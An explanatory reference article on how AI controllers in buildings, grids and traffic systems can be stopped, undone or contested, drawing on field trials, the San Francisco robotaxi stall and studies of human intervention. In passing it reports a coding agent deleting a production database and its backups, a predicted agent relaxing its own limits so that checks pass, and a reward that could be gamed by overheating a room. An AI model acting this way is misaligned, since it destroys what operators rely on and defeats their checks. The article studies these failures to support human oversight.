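# Overriding, undoing and appealing AI decisions in buildings, power grids and traffic systems

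## How an AI decision becomes a physical effect

Buildings, power grids and road junctions have run on automatic control for decades. A thermostat switches a boiler, a relay disconnects an overloaded line, and a signal controller gives each approach a green light in turn, without a person confirming each step. More recently, engineers have added artificial intelligence to these systems, often as software that works out a control strategy from recorded data. In *direct control*, the software's output goes to the equipment without a person approving each action. In *advisory use*, a person reads the output and decides whether to act on it.

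Under direct control, a room may warm or a street may lose power before anyone looks at the decision. The *operator*, the organisation or person running the equipment, can try to override the controller or undo its action. The *affected person*, such as a tenant, an electricity customer or a pedestrian, usually has no access to the controls and can only challenge the decision afterwards. How much either can do depends on what lies between the command and its effect.

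### One decision in a cooling plant

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how an AI decision becomes a physical effect. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, put a learned controller in charge of the cooling plant at two sites for three months each. One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In both, machines called chillers make cold water, pumps send it around the buildings, and fans blow room air across coils cooled by the water.

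Suppose the controller raises the chilled-water setpoint from 42 to 42.5 degrees Fahrenheit to save electricity. A *setpoint* is the target value that equipment tries to hold. The decision starts with about 50 sensor measurements of temperatures, water flows and which machines are running, refreshed every five minutes. These measurements can be wrong. Luo and colleagues found chiller thermometers that had drifted away from the thermometer on the shared pipe, and the readings jumped after a recalibration.

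The AI policy, which turns readings into commands, then has about a minute to choose an action. It generates 100,000 candidates, each a list of twelve settings and on-off switches. A group of neural networks predicts how each candidate would affect energy use and 24 conditions that the building managers want kept within limits. Each prediction has an average μ and a spread σ, which measures how much the networks disagree. The policy keeps a candidate only if μ + ασ ≤ *u* for every condition, where *u* is the limit and α sets the degree of caution. It normally picks the remaining candidate with the lowest cautious estimate of energy use. On some steps it favours candidates on which the networks disagree so that it can learn from the results, which makes the occupants part of a small experiment.

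The chosen settings go to the building management system, the computer that runs the plant. It runs safety checks and can alter a command before passing it on. Luo and colleagues call the settings "recommendations", but this computer accepts them rather than a human operator, so this counts as direct control. The chiller's own control loop then adjusts the machine until the water leaving it matches the new target.

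Some AI systems control equipment more directly. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes one for hotels that computes how far to open each chilled-water valve, from 0 to 100 per cent. A fixed limiter lets a valve move by at most 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle, so one bad output cannot move it from shut to fully open.

After an actuator moves, the building takes time to respond. When the chilled water is slightly warmer, it removes less heat and moisture from the air, and the rooms gradually warm. A change in water flow takes effect within about five minutes, and the effect disappears as quickly. The order in which the chillers start can change only every few weeks, and Luo and colleagues did not let the AI make that decision.

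Shoppers, residents and patients feel the conditions that the AI's commands produce but never see the commands. The trial set 59 limits on the commands, which had to hold without exception. It also set 24 limits on the resulting conditions. The team accepted small violations of these, and the protection they gave occupants depended on how accurately the networks predicted the conditions.

### Stopping, undoing and contesting

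The same trial shows why the word "reversible" can be misleading. The AI and the plant's ordinary controller ran the plant on alternate days. Control switched immediately, but the effects of the previous controller's decisions persisted in the water and the walls, so the researchers discarded two hours of data after every handover to keep those effects out of the next controller's results.

An AI decision raises three separate questions: whether the operator can stop further actions, whether anyone can undo the existing effect, and whether an affected person can contest the decision and obtain a remedy (restored service, money, an explanation or a changed rule).

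Stopping an AI controller, undoing its effects and contesting its decision can each be possible when the other two are not. For example, a controller might let a shop's storeroom overheat one night. If the shop is a pharmacy whose insulin has already spoiled and whose lease rules out any claim, the night manager may be able to switch the AI off but can't undo the damage or contest the decision. If the shop sells soft drinks under the same lease, and only an unreachable vendor can stop the controller, the effect can still be undone because the drinks cool down again the next day. If the shop is a pharmacy with spoiled insulin and the same unreachable vendor, but its lease pays compensation, the shopkeeper can only contest the decision.

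Stopping an AI decision depends on equipment, specifically an *override* (a command that takes precedence over the AI's) and usually a *fallback controller* (a simpler, previously tested controller that takes over). Undoing the decision depends on the physical process and on what was in the room. Contesting it depends on contracts and law. A vendor's assurance that staff can take back control at any moment therefore covers only stopping the decision, not undoing or contesting it.

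### Four grades of effect

The grades below are this reference's own classification. They sort effects by what it takes to put them right.

| Grade | Example | What putting it right takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible at little cost | A changed temperature setpoint | A new command and a short wait |
| Recoverable after delay and expense | A disconnected feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a district | Checks, switching and sometimes a repair crew, while customers go without power |
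| Only compensable | Medicine that heat has spoiled | Nothing restores the goods, but money can replace them |
| Irreparable | Injury or death | Nothing; a payment may follow but does not replace the loss |

The grade applies to a command's effect, which depends on where the command is carried out. Raising a temperature setpoint matters little in a corridor, but it can destroy stock in a clinic's medicine store or kill a frail resident in a flat during a heatwave. A utility can reconnect a feeder after disconnecting it, but someone in a home on that feeder may depend on a ventilator. An operator who grades commands by how easily the equipment returns to its old state will grade many of them too low, because the worst harm is to people and goods that the sensors do not monitor.

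### Rules, learned controllers and language-model agents

In conventional automation, engineers write the rule. The cooling plants in the Luo trial normally followed a Sequence of Operations, a programmed list of when to start each machine and which setpoints to give it, so the same readings always produced the same commands. Model predictive control, a more elaborate method, uses a model of the building to forecast the results of different actions, and an optimiser picks among them. Both methods are forms of supervisory control, the layer that sets targets for individual machines. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of control for heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), treats them as the traditional approaches to this layer and machine learning as the newer one.

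A learned controller gets its rule from data. In reinforcement learning, the method used in both the Luo and the Ali systems, software adjusts its policy to earn a higher numerical reward. For Luo and colleagues, the reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. A reward can cause failures that a written rule would not. Ali and colleagues removed any bonus for using less energy than the target, because the software could have earned it by keeping a valve shut while the room overheated. Training on old records can also cause errors. The Sequence of Operations had kept many settings constant, so the networks that Luo and colleagues trained on its history often made predictions that didn't depend on those settings at all.

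A learned controller reads a fixed list of measurements and returns a fixed list of settings. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, a proposed framework for AI agents in energy systems, emphasize that engineers can therefore freeze such a controller, test it and seal the version, as they would any other equipment. This is true only while the weights, the numbers that encode what the controller has learned, stay frozen. Luo and colleagues retrained their model daily, and the hotel system has a nightly learning process that can replace the policy, so a test certificate for either would cover a version that may no longer be running.

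A language-model agent receives a goal in words and chooses for itself which documents and measurements to read and which tools to call. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes supervision harder. A monitor can catch a reinforcement-learning controller that breaks a limit, because the limit stays fixed. A language-model agent that finds no solution within the limits may relax one of them, and the later check then uses the relaxed limit. This is a prediction, because the few energy agents built so far act on simulators.

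The kinds also differ in speed. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a language-model system for chillers that needs about two seconds per control step. That is fast enough to choose which chillers to run but far too slow for control loops that act several times a second.

### Where AI has direct control

Of the three systems, buildings have gone furthest in letting AI act without human intervention. Trane (2023) was advertising a service that improves a building's settings this way, using software from the Montréal company BrainBox AI. Its parent, Trane Technologies, bought BrainBox AI in January 2025. According to Amazon's *Trane Technologies and AWS collaborate to accelerate energy efficiency and building decarbonization* (1 December 2025), the software "autonomously optimizes" heating and cooling at three Amazon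 Grocery fulfilment centres in North America. It cut energy use there by nearly 15 per cent, and the companies planned to extend it to more than 30 sites. Trane Technologies' *AI and Energy Management* also lists 600 Dollar Tree shops and Dubai's Meera Tower, a 52-storey residential building where the software affects people in their homes. Jean-Simon Venne, the founder of BrainBox AI, told Sustainable Business News that the platform had been gaining hundreds of buildings a week since the acquisition.

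All of this information comes from the seller or its customer, and none of it shows how much of the control is learned. BetaKit's *Trane and BrainBox AI open Montréal lab to cut energy waste* describes demonstrations in which the software starts cooling early before a hot day and eases off the chillers when a party ends, both of which a programmed rule could do. Neubauer and colleagues judge that reinforcement learning and model predictive control remain limited in routine building operation. Both accounts can be true, because hundreds of buildings a week is a small number compared with the world's building stock. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that even the Luo trial consisted of two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

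Other building systems only advise. Honeywell launched Forge Cognition, a platform of AI agents, on 14 October 2026 after a trial covering about 900 pieces of equipment at Nvidia's Voyager headquarters. The platform has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, but Honeywell's chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, said, "We have not opened up an autonomy right now" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*). He expected people to stay in the loop for perhaps two or three years, after which customers would decide when to switch.

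The hotel controller that Ali and colleagues built was also still running "in shadow" on 104 units in November 2026, logging its proposed valve positions but never executing them. Changing its status in a register would let it write to the equipment. In both products, somebody can end advisory use by changing a setting, with no visible change to the hardware.

Field evidence for language models is limited. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and found four pilots and no sustained operation. In the strongest pilot, Office-in-the-Loop, a model issued setpoints in a real office for about seven and a half weeks, with people in the loop.

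In power grids, the named uses of AI in 2025 and 2026 are mostly forecasting, planning and advice. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), co-written by staff of the transmission operators RTE and TenneT, describes how control-room engineers look for solutions by hand and check them in simulations. It proposes an AI that would recommend actions against overloads.

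The situation was similar a year later. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reported in October that utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that outputs nobody can audit hold back wider use. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for planning new grid connections. That work does not involve operating switches. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported in July that the US Department of Energy was funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. These tools are a step closer to the controls, but funding them does not mean they have been connected to breakers.

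Conventional protection equipment already disconnects overloaded power lines without human approval. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, would also allow AI to act without approval when balancing load within milliseconds, because people are too slow, but would require approval before AI restores service after a failure. Zhang and colleagues consider an intermediate case, in which an agent replans generation through the day. If the agent only advised, a dispatcher would have to understand and act on each plan within a fifteen-minute cycle, so Zhang and colleagues would have a person check selected stages instead. AI already controls some electricity demand directly, since any AI that runs a chiller also switches electrical load.

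Traffic signals have a longer history of acting on their own. *Chat2SPaT* (2025) traces it from fixed timings to actuated control, which responds to detected vehicles, and then to adaptive systems. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), a review from August, lists the methods that control signals as fixed-time or actuated logic, optimisation, max-pressure control (which favours the movements with the greatest imbalance of queues) and multi-agent reinforcement learning. The list includes learned controllers but doesn't show how many junctions they run. Any in use probably sit within an older hierarchy. *The Real Deal* (2022) reported that 90 per cent of US signal systems had three levels: a management centre at the top, field master controllers coordinating groups of junctions, and a local controller at each junction.

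Language models remain advisers in traffic signal control as well. *Virtual Traffic Police* (2026) explains that they may answer too slowly and that an unreliable decision at a junction can cause a crash. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) describes a design that passes every final action through explicit signal constraints. In traffic simulators, researchers have let language models pick the signal phases themselves.

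## How much time there is to intervene

An override helps only if it takes effect before the harm does. The *time available* is the time between a command and the point after which nobody can prevent or fully undo its effect. Three things use it up: someone or something has to detect that the command was wrong, decide what to do, and act. An override is useful only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(available)

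The third term, acting, includes the time the equipment takes to respond after someone presses the button. Switching the AI off with one click is only part of this term, which is often the shortest.

Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for chemical plants use a similar quantity. In functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, the *process safety time* is the interval between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if no protective system acts. The system has to detect the failure, decide how to respond and finish acting within that interval. A common rule of thumb allows it half of the interval and leaves the rest as margin.

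Process safety time runs from a fault to an event such as a burst vessel. The time available to intervene starts with a command, which equipment may carry out without any fault, and it can end long before anything bursts, for example when medicine spoils. An operator who relies on the process safety time from an equipment safety study may therefore overestimate the time available.

Process plants don't rely on people when there is too little time for them to intervene. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes the usual layers of protection, in which an operator first responds to an alarm, an automatic shutdown then acts if a measurement crosses a threshold, and relief valves and physical containment back up both.

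### A room without cooling

Suppose an AI controller switches off the cooling to a room on a hot day. Heat flows in at a rate proportional to the difference between the outdoor temperature *T*_out and the room temperature *T*, so the difference shrinks exponentially:

*T*(*t*) = *T*_out + (*T*_0 − *T*_out)e^(−*t*/τ)

Here *T*_0 is the starting temperature and *t* is the time since the cooling stopped. The time constant τ is the room's capacity to store heat divided by the rate at which heat leaks in per degree of temperature difference. Thick masonry and insulation raise τ, and large windows lower it. After one time constant, the temperature difference has shrunk by 63 per cent.

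If it is 35 °C outside and 24 °C inside, and we assume τ is 10 hours, the formula becomes *T*(*t*) = 35 − 11e^(−*t*/10). The room reaches 28 °C when e^(−*t*/10) = 7/11, which gives *t* = 10 ln(11/7), or about 4.5 hours.

If 28 °C is the limit, staff have 4.5 hours before the room reaches it. In that time, a controller on the five-minute cycle of the Luo trial would issue 54 more sets of commands. The choice of alarm can use up most of those hours. An alarm set at 26 °C goes off after 2 hours and leaves 2.5. An alarm set at 27 °C, which a building manager might prefer because it produces fewer false alarms, goes off after 3.2 hours and leaves about 80 minutes. An engineer who lives an hour away would then have 20 minutes to find the fault and get the chillers running. An alarm on the command itself ("cooling off, 35 °C outside") would go off within minutes and leave nearly all of the 4.5 hours.

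The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. With a τ of 3 hours, the room reaches 28 °C in 1.4 hours. Heat from people, computers and sunlight raises the temperature the room drifts towards. If that temperature rises from 35 to 40 °C, the original estimate falls from 4.5 hours to 2.9. Using a single time constant is also a simplification. Air warms in minutes and walls take hours, so the air in a real room would warm faster at first than the formula predicts.

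The temperature limit depends on what the room contains. Many medicines are labelled for storage below 25 °C, and the example room passes 25 °C after 57 minutes. A short time above the limit doesn't necessarily spoil them, but a manager who had planned around 4.5 hours would have the wrong deadline.

### Seconds at a junction, milliseconds in a substation

At a road junction there is much less time to intervene. The *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the US federal rulebook for signs and signals, recommends a yellow light of three to six seconds. Once a controller ends a green light, drivers on that road start braking, and a few seconds later the cross traffic moves. Nobody in a traffic management centre could notice the decision, judge it and cancel it in that time.

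People can still supervise signal timing over repeated cycles. One badly timed green usually just delays drivers, and a timing plan that gives a side street too little green time repeats the mistake every cycle, so an engineer has many minutes to see the queue and change the plan. The dangerous error is showing green to two conflicting movements at once, and only an automatic device at the junction is fast enough to catch that.

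Power-grid protection acts too fast for a person to intervene. A protective relay detects a fault and signals a circuit breaker to open. A fast relay typically does this within one or two cycles of the current, or about 17 to 33 milliseconds on a 60-hertz grid. Zhang and colleagues say that protection and primary frequency control (the automatic response that steadies the grid after a sudden imbalance) operate within milliseconds to seconds. They would keep AI agents out of these control loops because the equipment has to behave predictably and pass tests before installation. An engineer makes the important human decision earlier, when choosing the relay's settings.

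Relays and most signal controllers are conventional automation, but AI agents that work on computers can also act within seconds. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. An agent with similar access to building or grid switches could act just as fast. The paper analyses 695 documented failures between AI agents and people. In 60 of them, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop it, and 54 of those 60 involved agents working with high autonomy. The counts come from publicly reported incidents, so they don't show how common the problem is.

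### How quickly people take over

A person who has been watching an automatic system is poorly prepared to take over, even when there is nominally enough time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually includes taking over when something unusual goes wrong. But the operator's manual skills fade without practice, and people can't concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens.

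Bainbridge also pointed out that operators need to know the current state of a process before acting on it. Operators who control a plant by hand build up that knowledge continuously, and they would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called to an automated plant by an alarm has to gain the same knowledge while the fault develops.

She also argues that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person can't reliably check those decisions as they are made. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and by then the commands have gone out. This argument applies especially to learned controllers, such as the one in the Luo trial, which evaluated 100,000 candidate actions at each step.

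Wang and colleagues see the same problem among ordinary users. A Tesla driver had used Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, regularly for months and had posted videos praising it. Because it had performed well, he had come to believe that he didn't need to watch. On his last trip the system was on for 37 of 41 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car then drove under a lorry crossing the road.

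Nuclear plant design rules allow for the time operators need to take over. Under the 30-minute rule, used in several countries, a plant's safety analysis can't assume that operators act in the first 30 minutes after an accident begins, so automatic systems have to handle the accident until then. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 instead sets minimum response times that depend on the type of event and the actions required. Both design rules are deliberately cautious, and operators may well act sooner.

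A building manager restarting a chiller has a much simpler job than a reactor operator, so 30 minutes is probably too strict for many buildings, but it's still a useful yardstick. The example room allows that much time if the alarm comes early. At a junction or a relay, the time available is at least hundreds of times too short.

### San Francisco's stalled robotaxis

During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, many AI systems needed human help at the same moment. A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30 per cent of the city, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). Traffic signals went dark, and Waymo's driverless, AI-controlled taxis had to cross junctions without them.

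According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the blackout caused a spike in requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting in the road for an answer.

Each car detected that it was in difficulty and sent a request for help, but deciding how to respond took too long because the requests were waiting in a queue.

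It is uncertain how many people were answering. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo said it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or one for every 43. But according to SFCTA's summary of the same city hearing, on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose the ratio. The figure of 70 also doesn't show how many operators were on shift that December evening.

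The timing of requests matters more than the ratio of cars to operators. As a rough illustration, suppose all 70 operators were working and each request took 30 seconds. They could answer 140 requests a minute, which is plenty if the requests are spread out. But if 1,000 cars sent requests at once, the last would wait about seven minutes. The 30 seconds and the 1,000 simultaneous requests are invented figures, but any fixed staff faces the same problem when one event makes every machine request help at once. A remote centre supervising hundreds of AI-run buildings would face this in a heatwave.

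The number of stalled cars is also unclear. KQED and SFCTA both report more than 1,500, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000. The local television report *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes the figure as nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That would fit a fleet of 1,000 if some cars stopped more than once.

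The delay affected emergency services, which had no part in the queue. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars got in their way, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes the city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, as saying that dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. People outside Waymo relied on the hotline to get a car moved, but the same surge had overloaded it. Waymo suspended its robotaxi service that evening, and crews had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

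Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Clearing the streets may also have been technically difficult. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system handles each car's request separately. Axios adds that the power cut took down cellular networks, which remote help depends on.

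Waymo told the hearing that it had since updated the whole fleet to handle dark junctions better, improved its staffing for major incidents and changed how its team responds to power cuts. The software update shortens the queue by having the cars request human checks less often. This is probably the only fix that works at scale, but it removes some of the checks Waymo had added to make sure the car made the safest choice.

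A California law, AB 1777, gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line that connects first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds. But the fire department's deputy chief, Patrick Rabbitt, told the hearing that remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled car even after firefighters get through.

Waymo cars were also involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, and Mayor Daniel Lurie then called for statewide standards (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November Waymo paused its San Francisco service again when a storm flooded streets and several robotaxis got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). A blackout, a holiday crowd and a storm each affect many cars at once, which is when a shared pool of human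 helpers is least able to keep up.

### The stop button at Davis station

People can also fail to intervene when the problem is easy to detect, the button is close and there is plenty of time. Perez describes a case with no AI and hardly any automation. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat.

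Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the escalator's marked stop button until a transit employee stopped the machine at 5:21, and the victim died ten days later.

Pressing the button would have taken a second, but the decision to press it was never made. Perez finds the same failure to decide among trained professionals. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach becomes unstable, but he cites Flight Safety Foundation research showing that they do so only about 3 per cent of the time.

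The transit authority ran a campaign to remind riders that they could press the emergency button. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped a second person, and this time somebody pressed the button within about two minutes. One repeat doesn't prove that the campaign made the difference, since different people were there and the first case had been in the news. But it suggests that people can decide faster if they know in advance that stopping the machine is their job.

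Making a stop button easier to use also makes misuse more likely. Washington's transit authority once left its escalator stop buttons unpublicised because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled him or her. A building manager deciding whether to put a visible "pause AI" button in a lobby faces a milder version of this tradeoff between easy access and misuse.

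### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, also tried to measure how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, and set aside 80 incidents to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then each coded the other 1,400 independently. Perez excluded 187 in which the AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

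In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, the harm wasn't stopped. Withdrawing a product after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. For example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall knocked into a small child in 2016 and went back to its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez's study records no stop.

Institutions were responsible for 209 of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew systems, agencies and courts issued orders, and providers cut off access. The other 32 came from technical mechanisms that acted in real time. This reliance on institutions is discouraging for physical systems, because institutions are slow. Perez counts Microsoft's removal of its abusive chatbot Tay in 2016 as a success, but it took up to a day, which is far too long for an overheating room.

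For each incident, the study also assessed whether someone could have stopped the system. In 340 of the 972 incidents where nobody did, a way to stop it existed but went unused. In the other 632, a way to stop it was possible but not in place, usually for lack of legal authority (506 cases) rather than technology (126). For physical harms, the technology was missing more often (51 cases) than the legal authority (13).

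These judgements about feasibility are the weakest part of the study. The two models agreed on only 60 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 41 per cent of cases. Many disagreements were about whether a stop was available but unused or possible but absent. Perez settled disagreements using rules he had fixed beforehand and his own review. The coding recorded the legal or technical label only after that step, so there is no measure of how well the models agreed on it.

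The result for physical harms needs even more caution. Perez calls that breakdown exploratory because it wasn't in his registered plan. Of the 51 technical cases, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems with no equipment to halt, and most of these were linked to self-harm or bad medical advice. Another 15 involved vehicles and 9 involved robots. At most, the remaining nine involved anything like a building or grid controller, so the finding is only suggestive for those systems.

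The 80 per cent figure is more robust. It rises to about 86 per cent if the contested cases are coded the other way, and it is 83 per cent among the incidents that both models coded identically. But it covers only reported failures. If a technician notices a bad command and cancels it, nobody writes a news story, so the database misses many of the most successful interventions.

### Holding back irreversible commands

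If people can't respond much faster, an operator can try to give them more time. Perez observes that no rule can make a train's brakes work faster, but a speed limit can keep the braking time short enough to avoid the hazard. He similarly proposes that, for certain actions by AI agents, the law require a delay between the instruction and its irreversible effect so that an authorised person could step in. For example, a bank would hold a transfer before settling it, or a computer would keep deleted files recoverable for a while.

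A hold of length *D* adds *D* to the time available:

*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(available) + *D*

Holding a command for ten minutes before it runs helps only if somebody sees it while it is pending. If nobody is watching the screen, the hold only adds a ten-minute delay. Wang and colleagues warn that people can fall into approving commands without checking them, or that the approval step can be missing for the one operation that matters.

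The hold also delays correct commands, and in an emergency that can cost more than the mistakes it prevents. Let *p* be the share of commands that are wrong, *q* the chance that someone catches a wrong one during the hold, *H* the harm this avoids, and *C* the cost of delaying a correct command. The hold is worth having if

*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If one disconnection in a thousand is wrong, a reviewer catches half of those, and each would have caused a million dollars of harm, the left side is 500 dollars. When a utility plans to disconnect a feeder for overnight repairs, waiting ten minutes costs almost nothing, and the reviewer might find that someone on the line depends on a ventilator. But when a large power station has failed and the grid's frequency is falling, *load shedding* (deliberately disconnecting some customers to keep the rest of the grid running) has to happen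 within seconds. Waiting ten minutes to disconnect the same feeder could then help bring down the whole network.

Perez accepts this and would require delays only for actions whose potential harm justifies them, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous. Deciding who declares an exception is difficult. If the AI can label its own command an emergency, the delay protects against very little. It would be safer to tie the exception to a measurement the AI can't alter, such as the grid frequency from a separate meter.

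A hold works for a discrete act like opening a breaker, but not when a room overheats because the controller keeps failing to turn on the cooling, since there is no command to hold back. For gradual control, limiting the rate of change has a similar effect. In the hotel system that Ali and colleagues built, for example, the limiter makes a valve take about 50 minutes to close fully.

### Matching human checks to the time scale

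Zhang and colleagues instead propose fitting the human role to the time available. Their A-CPES framework for energy agents has five modes. In all five, the agent gathers information, formulates the problem and finds a solution. The modes differ in where the agent's output takes effect and in what a person checks.

| Mode | What the person does | Time scale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Reads the output, which changes nothing by itself | Any | Analysis only |
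| Advisory | Passes or rejects every plan | Hours to days | Day-ahead plans, scheduling of outages |
| Approval | Checks selected stages | Minutes to hours | Replanning generation during the day |
| Envelope | Sets limits and steps in if the agent leaves them | Seconds to minutes | Voltage control, energy storage |
| Negotiation | Audits afterwards | The settlement cycle | Deals with groups of small energy producers |

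The mode depends on how much information the decision needs from different parts of the system, how hard it would be to physically reverse an error, and how long a person has to react. Negotiation is a separate case because the agent signs commitments with outside parties and can't withdraw them, so a check during the process would come too late.

The envelope mode is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence on human takeover. If the agent leaves its limits, the person on duty has seconds or minutes to step in and may not have looked at the system for hours. The operators Bainbridge described wanted a quarter of an hour to understand what the plant was doing. The mode seems workable only if a fallback controller or other automatic system can hold the equipment steady while the person catches up.

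A separate scale sets how much freedom the agent has. At A0 the operator doesn't use an agent. At A1 the agent may only read data, and at A2 it may advise. At A3 it may formulate problems and relax constraints from an approved list but can't carry anything out. At A4 it may act within limits that apply to every step as well as to the end result, and it has a quota for the commitments it makes to others. At A5 it operates under supervision with the full set of permissions.

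Zhang and colleagues would treat the level like the setting on a protective relay. Engineers would choose it based on evidence and check it again whenever the agent's memory or tools changed. Evidence for a higher level would have to come from rare operating conditions rather than from accumulated running hours. This rule is sensible because a year of mild weather shows very little about how an agent would handle an ice storm.

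At A4 and A5 the operator would also have to hold regular "unplug-the-agent" drills, in which staff withdraw the agent and measure whether the people on duty can take over within the original time scale. Power companies already rehearse equipment failures in a similar way. The unplugging drills are meant to catch the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Zhang and colleagues stress that this loss doesn't show up in the agent's own performance figures, which may look excellent even while staff are losing their skills.

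Nobody has tested the framework in a working grid, but its most practical idea is the drill, which a building manager could adopt without the rest. In the Luo trial, the cooling plant went back to the ordinary controller every other day. This was unintentionally similar to a drill because it kept the conventional software in use, but it didn't give the staff practice.

How much a drill reveals depends on how the operator runs it. In San Francisco, remote staff could presumably answer one car's question quickly, so a drill with one car would have gone well. A realistic drill would have sent them hundreds of requests at once. An announced drill also measures only the time to decide and act, not the time to detect the problem, because everyone already knows that the agent is disconnected. Disconnecting the agent without warning would test all three, but on a live system that is serving customers.

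## Which command wins when a person and an AI disagree

Even when a person reaches the controls in time, another command may override theirs. The AI may send a new command five minutes later, or a fire alarm may trigger a different fan speed. Fixed rules determine which command the equipment follows. Most of these rules predate learned controllers, and they differ between buildings, grids and road junctions.

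### Sixteen levels in a building

Many large buildings use BACnet, a communication standard that lets equipment from different manufacturers exchange readings and commands. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, maintains it. Any output that several parties can command, such as a fan's speed, has a *priority array* of sixteen slots, from 1 (highest) to 16 (lowest). In an official interpretation, ASHRAE (2025) reprints the rule that determines which command applies. Each command goes into the slot that matches its priority number, or into slot 16 if it has no number. The device continuously checks for the highest-priority slot that contains a value and applies that value. Lower-priority slots keep their contents but have no effect.

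To release a command, the sender writes Null, a marker meaning "no command", into the same slot. Writing zero doesn't work, because a zero in slot 8 is a command to hold the fan at zero. Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* explains that if all sixteen slots contain Null, the device uses a preset value called the Relinquish_Default.

Only five levels have a fixed purpose:

| Level | Purpose | Example |
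|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual life safety | A caretaker controls the lighting by hand during a fire |
| 2 | Automatic life safety | A smoke signal locks a fan off |
| 5 | Critical equipment control | A fan stays off until its damper has opened |
| 6 | Minimum on/off time | A motor that has just started runs for a set time |
| 8 | Manual operator | A building manager sets a fan from a workstation |
| 3, 4, 7, 9–16 | Free for the owner to assign | Schedules, control programs, an AI |

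The smoke and damper examples come from Siemens' *HVAC Room Control*, which puts ordinary temperature control at level 15. In this order, some human commands rank above automatic ones and others rank below them. A person fighting a fire outranks the automatic alarm, but a building manager's command, at level 8, has to wait until a motor's minimum running time ends.

Owners can also assign the free levels in ways that produce surprising results. The University of Minnesota's *Division 25 Integrated Controls* (2024) puts time schedules at level 15 and ordinary operator commands at 16, so staff who want to overrule the schedule have to use the separate override at level 8. In WAGO's *Priority levels*, a manual for building controllers, an office light switch acts at level 8 and a holiday shutdown gets a higher priority, so an employee who came in during the holidays could press the switch without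 turning on the lights.

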